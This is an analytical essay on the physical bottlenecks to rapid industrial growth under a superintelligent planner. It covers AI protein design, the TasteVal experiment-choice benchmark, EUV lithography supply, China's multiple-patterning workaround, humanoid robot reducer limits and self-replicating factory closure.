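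GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to fit five targets. Specialised models then filled in the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

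A success rate of one in nine is very good for proteins. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, 20 designs give a 90% chance that at least one does. A laboratory can make 20 proteins, or 300, side by side with the same equipment, because they all consist of the same few building blocks. The same success rate would be far too low for gearboxes, since 20 new designs could need 20 sets of cutters and moulds. A protein that binds may still fail in other ways, such as being unstable, poisonous or too expensive to make, and none of these designs is a product yet.

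A second set of experiments, in which OpenAI's models rewrote parts of proteins that already worked, is more encouraging for manufacturing. Of 182 new versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 still bound (70%), as did 179 of 272 fragments of five antibodies used as medicines (66%). The task was easier because much of each protein stayed the same, and the success rate was about six times as high as in the first set. If engineering follows the same pattern, a planner with little time for testing should change a proven gearbox as little as possible, though small changes may not be enough to halve the amount of a scarce input.

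### Choosing better experiments

A planner that can't predict a result can still choose experiments that teach it more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability in AI research. It set eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, and gave each participant 40 hours on one advanced graphics chip. Participants described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote and ran the code for everyone so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

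Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 15 months.

If the same skill carried over to the robot joint, nine months of testing would shrink to 3.9, and the whole change would take 12.9 months if design were instant. This is probably too optimistic, because good judgment about what to try next reduces the number of test rounds without shortening each round. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes under ten minutes, whereas a single 1,000-hour oven test lasts 25 times as long as a participant's entire computing budget.

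The problems also gave participants a reliable score for each attempt, whereas a factory has no such score for how a joint will hold up in its tenth year. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models also paid too little attention to random variation, which would be dangerous in a factory. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, which is a little like approving a part after testing one sample.

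Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, by giving models the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones and asking them to predict the score. They divided the errors by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61. Because repeated runs differ randomly, no predictor could get the average error below about 0.21. The models have closed about half the gap between these figures, and on the present trend would close 90% of it by late 2030. The equivalent of that minimum in a factory is the variation between parts made in the same way on the same machine. A planner could learn how large the variation is, but would still have to measure a part to find out whether it was bad.

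Extra thinking seems to have been a modest substitute for experiments so far. In one trial, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53% more, and the range of uncertainty included no gain. A superintelligent planner would presumably get more out of its thinking.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most combined or tuned published methods, but so did most of the experts' submissions. The lack of novelty may matter less for bottlenecks than it sounds, since the engineers who worked around missing chips, valves and bearings didn't invent new components either.

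### Testing several designs at once

A planner with plenty of money and machines could make up for poor prediction by testing more designs at once. If each version of the joint has a one-in-three chance of passing, six versions tested together have a 91% chance that at least one passes. The planner would then probably finish testing in one three-month round, about as fast as a planner that was 90% sure of its first design.

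The calculation assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If all six use the same new grease and the grease breaks down, the planner learns only one thing from six prototypes. Jaffe and Sherburn make the related point about computing that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

Good prediction has another advantage over brute force, which is that it tells the factory what to prepare for. If the planner is confident of one design, it can order the tooling while the test is still running. With six candidates, it must either wait for the result or order six sets. These are the illustrative figures for the joint, in months:

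| Plan | Design | Testing | Tooling | Ramp-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Instant design | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Instant design, six versions tested together, one passes | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Instant design, one version passes first time, tooling starts at once | 0 | 3, during tooling | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Instant design, no testing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

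Starting the tooling early is a gamble, similar to the one Pfizer and BioNTech took with their COVID-19 vaccine. With a 90% chance of passing each round, the total time would average 9.3 months. With a one-in-three chance, it would average 15 months, and the factory would throw away an average of two half-finished sets of tools. A growing economy with scarce machine tools might not be able to sustain many such losses.

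### Waiving the rules

By the table's figures, waiving the test, as officials in *AI 2027*'s special economic zones might, would save no time compared with running it while the factory builds the tooling. A test that finishes before the tooling is ready causes no delay, so the planner may as well run it for the information. A waiver saves time only where a test takes longer than everything else, as a 10,000-hour creep test would for a turbine alloy made on existing equipment.

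A better organisation might have saved most of the year between the S53 landing gear's last strength test and its approval, since Olson lists no test results from that period. The Navy has already waived some requirements for another steel, M54. According to AIST, it agreed to let M54 replace an older steel, 300M, in selected landing gear parts of the F/A-18 fighter, generally without testing those parts or fully requalifying them. It did so because M54 performed better and it already had years of data on the steel. A planner could get more such waivers by choosing materials that are already thoroughly tested, which again favours familiar designs over new ones.

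If a zone waived a test without good reason, any faults the test would have caught could show up in customers' robots instead. The planner could limit the damage by fitting the new joint to one robot in a hundred for the first three months and watching those robots closely. But a test would also take three months, and an oven ages the joint faster than real use does.

### Machines that robots can repair

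One way to save time is to accept less reliable parts. Carmakers need very low failure rates because repairs are expensive and breakdowns can kill people. A robot factory whose robots can repair one another might tolerate much higher failure rates.

The number of parts in a large machine limits how far prediction could replace experiments. If a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts, and each works independently with a probability of 99%, only about one machine in 23,000 works. At 99.9% per part, 37% of the machines work, and at 99.99%, 90% do. This is an extreme case of O-ring production, in which one faulty part can ruin the whole product, so a target of 99% per part looks far too low.

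Redundancy solves the problem in theory. If the designer fits two of every part and either can do the job, each pair fails only once in 10,000 times, and the share of machines that work returns to 90%. But each machine then has 2,000 parts. If one of the original parts was the bottleneck, each machine now needs twice as many of it, when the aim was to halve that number. A second gearbox on a joint also doesn't help if the first one jams and locks the shaft.

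Repair works much better. If 1% of parts are bad on delivery, each machine has about ten bad ones, and robots could find and replace them before it left the factory. If each part also has a 1% chance of failing in any year of use, the machine breaks down about ten times a year. If a robot fixes each breakdown in half a day, the machine is idle for less than 2% of the time and uses only 1% more parts each year (again illustrative figures). If each repair has to wait two weeks for a spare, the machine is idle for more than a quarter of the time. So a 99% target is workable for machines that robots can open up, diagnose and fix from a stock of spares, but disastrous for others. If the part that fails most often is also the scarce one, repairs will keep using up the limited supply.

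Hardly anyone can repair a satellite, but the owner of a large fleet can accept losing a few. Aerospace Corporation's *Considerations for Proliferated Space Vehicle Qualification* (2026) recommends that satellite makers borrow methods from high-volume industries. It suggests pushing circuits beyond their normal limits during development to expose weaknesses, and showing that a design tolerates differences between units. These tests take some time before mass production starts, in order to avoid finding the same fault in hundreds of finished satellites.

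Accepting a shorter life for parts would save more testing time than accepting a higher failure rate. Allowing a failure rate of 1% instead of 0.1% mostly reduces the number of samples needed. If 1,000 hours in an oven represent ten years of use, a test for two years needs only 200 hours, which saves 33 days. In an economy that doubles every year, starting 33 days earlier means about 6% more output at any given date. But if the robots wore out after two years instead of ten, there would be a quarter fewer of them in use at the same rate of production, so the shorter test is worthwhile only if the parts turn out to last longer than it has shown.

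A planner can avoid that choice by starting production after 200 hours and leaving the samples in the oven. The samples age far faster than the robots, so they will have been through the equivalent of ten years by the time the first robots are a few weeks old. Any fault the oven can reproduce would then show up while the planner still had most of two years to replace the part. Other faults would appear in the robots first. If one was in a joint that every robot used, the repair robots would have it too, so the planner would be wise to keep some of them on the old design.

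## Building the machines that a new design needs

Even if a planner could design the example robot joint instantly and the design passed every test the first time, tooling and ramp-up would still take nine months. That estimate assumes the necessary machines are available to buy. They may not be, because machine makers usually build only enough for a slow-growing industry, and building more requires other machines and parts that may also be scarce.

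Suppose the grinding machines in gear factories last 20 years. While gear output is steady, the factories replace 5% of these machines each year. To double gear output in one year, they need as many new machines as they already have, plus the usual replacements, so the machine makers must produce 21 times as many as usual. If the machine makers need more equipment of their own to do that, their suppliers face the same problem.

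Gear factories can reduce the number of new machines they need by running their existing ones for more hours. A machine that runs one shift a day can triple its output by running three. The most advanced chip factories can't do this, because their most expensive machines already run day and night.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

A chip factory builds up each chip in dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern from a stencil, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory then develops the coating and etches the pattern into the material below. A standard optical formula gives the finest evenly spaced lines that one exposure can print:

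Half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the process, but it can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
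| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Lamps can't produce EUV light, and neither can lasers directly. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, turning each into a plasma that is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits a burst of EUV light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine works in a near vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. If one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high, according to the newsletter writer Winston.

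ASML began its EUV programme in 1997, according to its *Making EUV*. The light source in its 2010 prototype delivered one watt, far too little for production. The source's power then doubled about once a year, reaching 250 watts by 2018, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour. Some of the improvement came from ideas a planner might have had much sooner, such as flattening each tin droplet before blasting it. ASML says AI could now cut one simulation of the source from 24 hours to seconds. But EUV machines already exist, so the main issue for very fast growth is how quickly ASML can make more of them.

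### About 65 machines a year

ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. By October, ASML was saying that even these increases would not fully meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that some customers had already expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030.

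To double the number of EUV machines in use within a year, ASML would have to make as many as its customers already have. Its capacity for 2026 is smaller than its total sales in just the previous two years.

Redesign has helped more than these figures suggest. ASML's current standard machine exposes 230 wafers an hour, 44% more than its predecessor's 160, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. ASML also upgrades machines that customers already own. In April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, though it expects a commercial version to take some time. A planner could probably find more improvements like these, which would need far less new hardware than complete machines, but the rest of the chip factory would have to handle the extra wafers.

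ASML has 5,100 suppliers, which receive about 80% of the cost of its materials and parts. One of them, Carl Zeiss SMT, supplies all of its optics. ASML warns in its annual report that it could not do business if Zeiss failed to maintain or expand its capacity, according to longform.social. Winston writes that a standard EUV mirror takes months to make and a High-NA mirror takes about a year.

Zeiss can polish many mirrors side by side, so a slow process like this doesn't limit growth by itself, but it does increase the equipment needed. If each mirror takes a year and output doubles every year, the factory always has 1.44 times its current annual output in progress, compared with one year's output in an industry that isn't growing. It therefore needs 44% more polishing equipment for the same number of finished mirrors.

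Skilled people are scarce too. ASML's *Strategic report* says that engineers with the right expertise are typically not available from other industries, and that new employees take longer to train as the machines become more complex. A superintelligent planner would help a lot, since it could give any competent technician expert instructions. It might also persuade or pay ASML to let other firms build the machine, but those firms would still need their own polishing machines, measuring instruments and clean rooms.

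### From crates to working chips

Intel received the first High-NA machine for its Oregon factory in more than 250 crates, in 43 freight containers. To save time, ASML shipped the tested modules straight to Oregon without first assembling the whole machine in the Netherlands, Tom's Hardware reports. Installation was expected to take 250 engineers about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*. The engineers finished assembly in just under five months and then began calibration, according to All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*.

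That was in the spring of 2024. The first high-volume processors made with High-NA EUV came in July 2026, about two years and seven months after delivery, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel used it for only some layers of some of its processors, and got the same yields as with standard EUV. A new machine need not take that long, since this was the first of its kind and Intel had bought it mainly for research.

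Yield is the share of chips that work. If fatal defects fall at random on a wafer, a simple formula gives the yield:

Yield = e^(−area × defect density)

If wafers have an average of one fatal defect per square centimetre, the yield of one-square-centimetre chips is 37%. Engineers raise the yield by running real wafers through the factory, tracing the defects to their causes, changing the settings and running more wafers. Suppose, for illustration, that each round takes three months and removes half the defects. After three rounds, or nine months, the yield is 88%. A planner that could remove three quarters of the defects in each round would reach 94% after two rounds, or six months.

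Factories speed this up by overlapping rounds and testing parts of the process separately. Skipping the rounds would require predicting how thousands of steps interact and which machines are slightly dirty or out of adjustment.

### A chip engineer's estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung chip factory in the United States estimates that AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of world chipmaking capacity from 7% a year to 8.4–9.1%. For the most advanced chips, growth would rise from 14% to 16.8–18.2%. Total capacity would then double in eight or nine years instead of ten.

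In this account, AI would speed up planning, engineering, training and finding the causes of defects, but factories would still have to wait for machines, test wafers and concrete. The engineer estimates that building and installing a standard EUV machine takes seven to nine months, and that improving the yield of a leading process takes one to two years. Humanoid robots would hardly help, because everything in the factories except maintenance and repairs is already automated.

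The engineer is 70–80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks but calls the estimated 20–30% increase in growth rates a guess. The estimate doesn't come from a model, and it doesn't cover superintelligence, since AI that does today's office work faster would not necessarily invent a better machine. The engineer says several developments would justify a higher estimate, such as simulations that predict yield without test wafers, a completely different way to print chips, concrete that reaches full strength in hours, or ASML going from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

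ASML's plans fall well short of 200. But even with human managers and ordinary commercial demand, its capacity for standard machines in 2026 is nearly 50% higher than the number it sold in 2025. So the baseline growth rates partly reflect how much chipmakers have been willing to spend, and they would spend far more in the growth scenarios.

The argument from waiting times is also stronger for the next two or three years, which the estimate covers, than for a longer period. If a chip factory takes three years to build, starting ten today instead of one produces no extra chips until 2029, but then produces ten factories' worth. Slow construction delays growth but, unlike a shortage of EUV machines, doesn't limit how many factories builders can work on at once.

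### China's chips without EUV

Export controls have kept EUV machines, the scarcest in the chip industry, out of China. The United States restricted technology sales to the electronics company Huawei in 2019 and to China's whole chip industry in 2022 (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

Their main workaround is to pattern one layer several times on DUV machines. A single DUV exposure can't print lines with a half-pitch below 36 nm, but two interleaved sets of lines can reach 18 nm and four can reach 9 nm, slightly finer than a single standard EUV exposure. The sets have to line up almost perfectly. Some methods replace the extra exposures with extra coating and etching, but those steps also take time and cause defects.

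Losses from extra passes add up quickly. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers, each needing one EUV pass or four DUV passes, and each pass spoils 0.5% of the chips (illustrative figures). Then 90% of the chips survive with EUV, but only 67% with DUV. If the DUV chip also has to be 30% larger because its patterns are coarser, each wafer yields 43% fewer good chips than with EUV, and each good chip takes seven times as many passes.

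Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that repeated patterning has brought China close to 5-nanometre-class chips (a label for a generation of chips, not a measurement), which is further than many expected. But the method makes chips larger, lowers yields and lengthens production, and experts doubt that going further would make economic sense. Neither Huawei nor its chipmaker, SMIC, publishes the real costs and yields.

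Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of the Kirin 9030 found that SMIC was still packing more transistors into the same area, but that the chip was much less efficient than foreign rivals. Lee puts SMIC's process in the 7-nanometre class, so observers disagree on how far the workaround has come.

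Huawei is also making up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. In September it brought forward its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, and announced advances in connecting processors, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Linking chips works for AI because many processors can share a job, though they lose some time exchanging data and use more electricity. It also takes more chips. If each chip did half as much work as one made with EUV, the same computing would take 14 times as many passes in the example, instead of seven times as many.

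The workaround therefore depends on a large supply of DUV machines, and China has bought many from ASML. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, though much of that equipment makes simpler chips. Export controls cover some DUV machines too, so China is developing its own. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) cites reports that a Chinese immersion machine has entered mass production. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) describes a Chinese start-up's more radical plan to make 5-nanometre-class chips by 2029 without EUV, using materials only a few atoms thick.

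China has cut its use of scarce EUV machines to zero, a larger reduction than a successful redesign requires. But its chips perform less computation, making them requires much more use of DUV immersion machines, and the effort has taken years. A planner could improve the patterning recipes and design chips that lose less performance from coarser lines. It would also have reason to do this where EUV is available, so that it could save EUV for the layers that benefit most. However, ASML can make about 130 DUV immersion machines a year and plans to expand that capacity by 30%, the same as for EUV, so these machines would soon run short too.

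### How fast factories grew in wartime

Robots are an easier case. Denain and Rivière point out in a report for the research group Epoch AI that makers of the precision gears in robots work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. To estimate how fast robot production could expand, the report looks at how much sudden demand accelerated growth in the production of other complex goods. The last column gives doubling times calculated from the report's growth figures.

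| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
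| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four of these products doubled in about a year or less under human managers, so doubling one product's output in a year doesn't require superintelligence. But the factories relied on slack in a much larger economy, such as the American car plants that switched to making tanks.

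Synthetic rubber is the closest of these cases to a redesign. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off most of America's natural rubber in early 1942. Chemists already knew how to make a substitute, and the government paid for the plants. Building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, according to Denain and Rivière. Yearly growth of 4.65 times would multiply output a hundredfold in three years, but if output starts near zero, that may still be less than a country needs.

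If humanoid production accelerated in the same way after a surge in demand at the end of 2027, it would reach 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. This is well above the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after counting factories and parts. They put more weight on the lower estimate because past growth rates don't show which part will run out.

### Factories for ten million robots

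Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. New Chinese factories more often take 10 to 12 months. Converting a car plant, as *AI 2027* proposes, takes 6 to 10 months in the United States, so it saves a lot of time over building a new plant there, but little or none in China.

Denain and Rivière estimate the space required from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to the figure for car factories. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

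These numbers are modest for a large economy, but they assume a level of output per square foot that nobody has reached. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at the upper end, its output per square foot would have to rise twelvefold to match. Without that increase, making ten million robots a year would take about 240 such plants.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers do all of this, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are therefore a baseline that a superintelligent planner would try to beat. It would have the most room for improvement in the West, where building a plant takes much longer than in China even though physical steps such as setting concrete take no longer. Matching the best Chinese times everywhere would be a large gain, and it would require permission and good organisation but no new technology.

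### What simpler robots would do to the gearbox limit

Two kinds of reducer currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Each robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers, a type common in elbows. Suppliers make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so halving the number of planetary reducers in each robot would not raise the limit. The list also implies 12 strain wave gears per robot, and present output of those is enough for a million robots a year.

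Swapping one kind of reducer for another wouldn't help much either. If all three kinds were perfectly interchangeable, the 17 million made each year would be enough for about 770,000 robots with 22 reducers each. Removing joints helps more. The parts counts for the wheeled robots below are illustrative.

| Design | Planetary | Cycloidal | Strain wave | Robots a year at present supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
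| Humanoid | 6 | 4 | 12 | 500,000 |
| Humanoid with half the planetary reducers | 3 | 4 | 12 | 500,000 |
| Humanoid with half of both scarce kinds | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1,000,000 |
| Two arms on a wheeled base | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1,000,000 |
| One arm on a wheeled base | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2,000,000 |

With the original humanoid design, torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint angles would run out at about 1.25 million robots. A robot with fewer joints also needs fewer of these parts, so reducers would probably still run out first in making the one-armed robot.

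The one-armed robot uses a quarter as many cycloidal reducers as the humanoid and no planetary ones, and human engineers could design it now. Whether it can do the same work depends on the job. Denain and Rivière expect the first large markets to be in logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, which don't need very dexterous hands. Warehouses also have flat floors, but the robot couldn't do a job that required climbing a ladder. If a job took two one-armed robots to replace one humanoid, the pair would use half as many cycloidal reducers as the humanoid, instead of a quarter.

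Making a million one-armed robots a month would take six times the present supply of cycloidal reducers and four times the supply of strain wave gears. The humanoid would need a 24-fold increase in both of these scarce kinds of reducer. If reducer output doubled by 2028, makers could build 4 million one-armed robots a year, a third of the rate in *AI 2027*. Denain and Rivière's minimum for 2030 is a fourfold increase, which would allow 8 million a year. To reach a million a month in 2028, a planner would have to triple reducer output on top of the doubling or find a design with a third as many reducers, and start early enough to have the gear-cutting machines and assembly lines ready by then.

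## Designing an industrial system around what it can make itself

The one-armed robot still needs five reducers, and a planner that found a way around those would soon run into the next scarce part. It could avoid this by looking for a smaller set of products and machines that can make one another from common materials, and building only those, rather than trying to replace each missing part in today's products.

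This is probably the best case for fast growth through redesign. Engineers designed today's products when they could buy almost anything, and a carmaker that can order a special steel or a custom chip has little reason to do without it. A planner that treated every purchase as a limit on growth would avoid more of these purchases. Its success would depend on closure, the share of its inputs that the system can make itself.

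### A factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, NASA studied a robot factory for the Moon that would copy itself. As described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed", dig up soil, extract metals and other materials, and make and assemble the parts for a copy of itself within a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains the appeal with an example from an earlier NASA workshop, which had considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that weight would take 6,000 years, but one that copied itself would take less than 20.

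Filling one gap in such a factory can open others, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Freitas and Gilbreath show that this process ends only if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If that average is m, a list of N kinds of part grows to N ÷ (1 − m). As an illustration, a list of 1,000 kinds would grow to 2,000 if m were 0.5 and to 10,000 if m were 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never stops growing. A designer can lower m by using the same screws, motors and bearings everywhere. Human industry as a whole meets the condition, since it makes all its own machines, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

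The most detailed closure figures in the NASA study are for chemical elements rather than parts. They depend on how much soil the factory must process to get enough of each element:

Soil per kg of product = element's share of product ÷ (its share of soil × fraction recovered)

Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. If the factory recovered 93% of it, each kilogram of a machine that was 1% copper would need nearly 750 kg of soil. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil, so the same weight of aluminium would need only about 160 grams of soil. The lunar design uses aluminium wire, insulated with thread spun from melted rock.

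| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kg of product for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Main non-fuel materials used in the US, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

Choosing a shorter list of elements cut the digging by a factor of 66. All three mixes exceed 90% closure with 14 kg of soil or less, so most of the digging is for the last 10%. Freitas and Zachary (1981) suggested that importing the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper.

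Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier estimates that 90–96% closure was attainable for parts. The remaining 4–10%, nicknamed "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. But those estimates were for space factories that made other products, and 96% would presumably be harder to reach for a factory that also has to make its own machines.

The study lasted ten weeks, and its numbers are rough. Estimated masses ranged from 137 kg to more than 20 tonnes for the equipment that makes parts, and from 63 to 146 tonnes for the whole seed. At an output of 100 tonnes a year, the lightest seed would copy itself in under eight months and the heaviest in about 17.5 months. Freitas and Merkle report that NASA never funded the follow-up work. A factory on Earth would have richer ores and could buy from the world economy, so the lunar figures are more useful for illustrating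 the method than for estimating the closure a planner could reach here.

### The parts a printer has to buy

RepRap, a 3D printer that began at the University of Bath, is a small example that people have built. In *RepRap*, Rhys Jones, Haufe and colleagues describe how they chose a manufacturing process partly by asking which tools the printer could make. They ruled out lasers and inkjet heads because it could make neither, and milling because milling machines need massive cast bases to withstand the cutting forces. That left a process simple enough for a garden shed, in which the printer melts a plastic filament and lays it down in layers. The first copy, finished in 2008, worked as well as its parent.

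RepRap makes 13% of its own parts by number, or 48% if nuts, bolts and washers are ignored. Its owner buys the rest, such as motors, electronics, steel rods and belts. Sells (2009), in *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, thought that adapting the design could raise the 48% to 67%. Three new print heads, for resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible plastic, could raise it to 94%. The owner would still have to buy the motors, solenoids, conductive cable, heating element and some of the electronics.

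A closure percentage depends heavily on what one counts, and it is a poor measure of how hard the missing parts are to make, because a washer and a microcontroller each count as one part.

RepRap spread despite its low closure. Rhys Jones and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 machines existed after a year and a half, though some came from laser-cut kits rather than from other printers. They had meant the printer to depend on people, much as clover depends on bees, and pointed out that almost every living thing needs other species to reproduce. But 2,500 printers hardly affect the world's supply of small motors, while a system that kept doubling would eventually use all of it.

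### Whether some industries can grow without the rest

In January 2026 a manufacturing engineer made a similar argument about whole industries. The engineer argued that a group of industries that mostly supply each other could grow while the rest of the economy stood still, trading only for what it couldn't make, such as semiconductors or rare earths. Mines and machine shops, for example, can make ten times as much without ten times as many doctors. This challenges a common argument that if automation covers a share X of the economy and the rest can't grow, total output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − X), so automating 80% of the economy would multiply output by no more than five. The engineer objects that this treats the economy as a pipeline, in which every stage has to grow together, when it is actually a network of industries linked by what they buy from one another.

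A critic replied that the network is too tightly connected to split. Almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples. A separate group of industries, say in the Australian outback, would have to make nearly all of these about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. It would then be at least as large as a large country's economy and contain most kinds of industry, so the original limit would apply inside it.

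The engineer accepts that the group would be very big, but expects it to be far smaller than present-day manufacturing, which mostly makes consumer goods. It would need machine tools, sheet metal, wire, electric motors and many other things, but could leave semiconductors until later. The 1 ÷ (1 − X) limit would hold only until enough supply chains had closed into loops. Nearly all supply chains now lead back to human labour, so the engineer thinks automating the building and tuning of machines would make the biggest difference.

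Some of that automation depends on redesigning the product. Robots have trouble with floppy things such as cloth, insulation and bundles of wire. The engineer would remove these from the design instead of waiting for better robots. Electric cars already use rigid metal conductors for many high-voltage connections, and refrigerator makers form foam insulation inside the cabinet walls, so nobody has to handle sheets of it.

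The critic's point about size seems right but is less damaging than it sounds, because the special economic zones in *AI 2027* belong to the United States and China, which already have most kinds of industry. A planner there could convert existing factories instead of growing an economy from a seed in the desert. However, a group that starts out large has less of the world left to buy from. If it began with half the world's industry, the other half could supply its missing parts for at most a few doublings.

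### Specialised machines and general-purpose robots

The smallest workable system also depends on what kinds of machine it uses. Most factory work repeats the same motions millions of times, and a chain of simple devices that each make one motion can do it much faster than humanoid robots can. The engineer Eric Drexler therefore argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoid robots building more humanoid robots is the wrong picture of advanced manufacturing.

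Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make. In Drexler's example, each single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast. A chain of 1,000 devices would cost as much as ten robots and do the work of 10,000, which is 1,000 times as much work for the same money.

Designing so many special devices is expensive now, but Drexler expects AI to take over much of the work. It could design the product, the machines that make it and the tools that make those machines together, so that they suit one another. General-purpose robots would then do the rarer jobs, such as assembling a new production line. Drexler mentions a Chinese company that says AI-assisted engineering cut the cost of its chess-playing robot from around $40,000 to $1,000, although the robot is a toy and the figures are the company's own.

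If Drexler is right, the shortage of reducers matters less than the growth scenarios suggest, because a device that only pushes a part sideways doesn't need 22 precise joints. But specialised machines make closure harder, since each new kind may need new kinds of part. They are also worth building only at high volume. A chain of them that costs as much as ten robots is a waste if five robots could make everything the system needs. And if the planner kept redesigning its products, it would have to keep rebuilding the chains. A small system would therefore probably start with general-purpose machines and add specialised ones as it grew.

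### How imports limit output

An industrial system that can't make everything it needs has to import more each time its output doubles. As an illustration, suppose every 100 units of output require 2 imported units, and outsiders can supply 1,000 a year. Output then can't exceed 50,000 units a year. For each further doubling, either the imported share has to halve or outside supply has to double.

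The next table uses the same outside supply and a system that starts with an output of 1,000 units a year.

| Closure | Imported share | Highest output | Doublings before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 96% | 4% | 25,000 | 4.6 |
| 98% | 2% | 50,000 | 5.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 100,000 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |

Going from 90% to 96%, the bottom and top of NASA's range, allows only 1.3 more doublings, or about 16 months of growth for a system that doubles every year. Sells's improvements to the printer would cut the bought-in share from 52% to 6%. That would allow about three more doublings if all the bought-in parts were equally scarce.

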